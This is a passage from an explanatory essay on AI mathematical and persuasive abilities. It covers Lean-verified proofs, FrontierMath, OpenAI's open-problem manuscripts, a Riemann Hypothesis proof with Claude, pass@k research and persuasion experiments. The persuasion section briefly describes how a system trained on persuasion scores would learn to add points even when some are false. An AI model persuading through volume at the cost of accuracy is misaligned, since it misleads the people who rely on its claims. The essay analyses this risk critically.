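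This makes human judgement the target again. People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, so a model can still surpass their writing, as in Cunningham's example of a model that learned to write summaries people preferred. But if the people comparing answers can't tell a valid proof from one that only looks valid, the valid proof gets no more reward. They may prefer the invalid one because it is easier to read.

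### Mathematics with known answers

Mathematics suits the first kind of reward because a computer can check a whole proof, not only the final number. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language for proofs. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, adds them, and rewrites the sum as 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

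Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from the proof checker Lean. According to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025), its developers converted about 80 million mathematical statements into Lean and trained it on them with reinforcement learning. While working on a hard problem, it also makes up millions of similar ones and learns from those. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, including one that only five of the 609 contestants had solved. Another Google DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem, in geometry.

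A year later an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary prose without using tools, and three former medallists graded them. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reports that OpenAI attributed the score to recent advances in reinforcement learning and to the large amount of computation used for each answer, and said it hadn't trained the model specifically for the Olympiad. These results match those of very good students but don't surpass those of the best.

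After that, models improved quickly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of much harder problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to OpenAI's results table, which the software company Vellum reproduces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

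OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48, so it might have trained a model on them. GPT-5.4 Pro showed no sign of this, solving 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had kept back. Astra missed so few problems that it must have solved most of the ones Epoch kept back, provided the corrected set still includes enough of them.

The writer of each problem already knows its answer, so on any one problem a model can at best match that person. But a specialist in one field usually can't solve research problems in another, so a model that scores near 100% on the whole set probably does better than any single mathematician would. This is an inference from how mathematicians specialise, since nobody has measured a person's score on the whole set under the same conditions.

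### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no known solution for a model to have memorised, and a valid proof goes beyond what anyone had managed before. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* dates the first fairly famous case to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and the limit turned out to be wrong. In July someone submitted a 1.2-million-line Lean proof of this result, written with human help, according to a news list from Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean.

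In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's agents spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

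OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and that an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claims about famous questions, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

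The checks on these manuscripts are far from complete. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that affected the other two, and revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in some of the proofs without Lean code. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that an independent advisory group OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the results, and that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, which would show how much help the model got.

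Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. The company says there are thousands. Without them, it's hard to tell what kinds of problem the model can solve, though the proofs are no less valid. If each group of results answers one problem, OpenAI published a result for about one problem in eleven.

Even a successful Lean check can be misleading if the code proves something different from the text. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper. The same article reports that in late October OpenAI announced its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics.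 Outsiders can't check this claim because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists reviews it.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The best-checked result is also the most famous. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a certain function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for anyone to read.

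A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics in Lean.) The volunteers checked four things:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
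- Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check guards against the code proving a different statement. The fourth included two checkers that have been formally proved unable to accept a false result. Together these make an error very unlikely, but the certificate covers only the original hypothesis, not the more general version that Alpöge also claims to have proved.

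No one yet fully understands the proof. In its December 2026 *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that the proof has been "formally verified" but expects that understanding it will be arduous. The institute hasn't decided about the prize.

A human mathematician, Alpöge, also contributed to the proof. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that method doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

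The verified proofs go beyond anything mathematicians had established, so they meet even Cunningham's super-strong grade on those particular problems. On Riemann, however, Alpöge and Claude met that grade as a pair, and how far Claude would have got alone is unknown. Alessandro Maria Masullo may have proved it too, in a separate 900-page proof written without AI that other mathematicians are still checking. A model that solves hundreds of open problems but fails on thousands isn't better than every mathematician at all of their work, which includes choosing the problems and explaining the answers.

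### Did the base model already have the ability?

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model produces. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) tests whether this training teaches a model anything new or just makes the model produce its best solutions more often. The paper compares base models with versions trained on checkable rewards, using problems in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning.

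Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. The trained version has a 90% chance on each of seven of them but no longer produces the approaches that would solve the other three.

| | 1 attempt per problem | 100 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99% |
| Trained model | 63% | 70% |

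Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several model families and with several training methods. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given many. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models found. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning ability comes from the base model and is limited by it.

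If this is right, it supports the argument for text prediction, because the base model would already have learned from text how to solve the problems. Rewards would then improve reasoning in roughly the way that a low temperature improved chess play, except that a checker, not a vote, would choose the answers.

With many attempts, though, a high score on this measure may include lucky guesses. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 63% chance of guessing it correctly at least once in 1,000 attempts. Lucky guesses are less of a problem for the coding tasks, where a program usually has to pass several tests.

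The conclusion also depends on what counts as an ability. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a base model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of writing the whole proof is one in 10²⁰, so in practice it would never succeed. If training on easier problems raises the chance for each step to 90%, the chance of a complete proof rises to 12%. Mathematically, the base model could always have written the proof, but for practical purposes the trained model has a new ability. Comparisons with a few hundred or thousand attempts can miss gains of this kind, because they reveal nothing unless both models solve some of the problems.

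*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the conclusion more directly. A curriculum is a planned sequence of training problems, often from easy to hard. The order could matter a great deal, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong solutions. If it first learns to solve easier problems, some of its attempts at the hard ones may succeed, so there are correct solutions to reward. A limit that holds for training on a fixed set of hard problems may therefore not hold for a better sequence.

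A checker can also help without any further training. In the 20-step proof, a model that can check each step before moving on needs about ten attempts per step, or 200 in all, instead of 10²⁰ attempts at the whole proof. Lean can do much of this checking, although its checks don't show whether a valid step leads anywhere useful. AlphaEvolve, another system from Google DeepMind, works in a similar way. A language model writes many programs that construct solutions, and the system keeps the best tenth and builds on them, repeating this tens of thousands of times. Dong-A Ilbo reports that on 67 problems it mostly rediscovered the best known solutions, but found better ones in a few cases. A new result is therefore partly due to the search and the checker, whatever the model learned in training.

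Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike training on rewards, extended what a model could do. In distillation, a model learns from solutions written by a stronger model, usually by predicting them token by token. In their experiments, this imitation added new reasoning patterns, probably because the stronger model's solutions contained methods that the weaker one would hardly ever have found by itself.

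### Persuasion

No program can check whether an argument is persuasive, so researchers have to measure its effect on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this, with 18,978 written conversations involving 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results. The AI systems competed against ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters from the world championships.

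The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts could choose their topics and research them in advance, practised for hours, and could win bonuses of £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI systems were also more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. That result is harder to dismiss than a change of opinion on a questionnaire, because donating costs people money.

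The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from supplying more information, faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. The AI therefore beat these experts in ordinary online text conversations, but its messages were no more persuasive than theirs at the same length. The canvassers might also do better on a doorstep, where they can use their voices and people find it harder to leave.

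Persuading someone is also different from being right. Suppose one speaker makes five points, all true, and another makes twelve, four of them false. If listeners can't check the points as fast as they hear them, the second speaker may well persuade more of them. A system trained on such results would learn to make more points, even if some were false. When a system persuades by giving more information, it is especially important to know how much of that information is accurate, and a persuasion score doesn't measure this.

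Competitive debate separates persuasiveness from correctness even more clearly. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, which searches a large archive of evidence to argue full policy debates. Expert coaches preferred the cases it put together. Debaters generally have to argue for a proposal in one round and against it in another. A system that can win from both sides is good at debating, but at least one of its winning cases must support the wrong conclusion.

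### What can be credited to predicting text

A superhuman ability is direct evidence for the claim about text prediction only if the model had no other training that could explain the ability. The guessing game and BrainBench results meet this condition because base models beat people at both. The chess networks that outplayed the weak players they learned from also meet it, although they were trained on game records instead of ordinary text.

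The mathematical results can't show how far text prediction alone would have taken the models. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to a combination of pre-training (the training on text), reinforcement learning and alignment work, and a system can become superhuman through rewards alone. AlphaZero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Text must still have contributed a lot to the proofs, because a model that had never read any mathematics would hardly know Stepanov's method, let alone how to adapt it.

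Models' skill at persuasion may also come partly from training on rewards. A model may learn a lot about what changes minds by predicting how people reply to the sermons, adverts and campaign speeches in its training text. But the systems that beat the debaters were finished products, which developers normally train on human preferences too. Training a model to write answers that people like is close to training it to persuade them. The leading forecasting systems have had similar training, and they also use news searches and market prices.

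Researchers could measure more directly how much training on text contributes to mathematical ability by giving a base model and its reward-trained version the same open problems, Lean checker, and amount of computation. If the base model solved nearly as many problems, most of the ability would have come from predicting text. If it solved only the easy ones, however many attempts it made, the rewards would have contributed much more.
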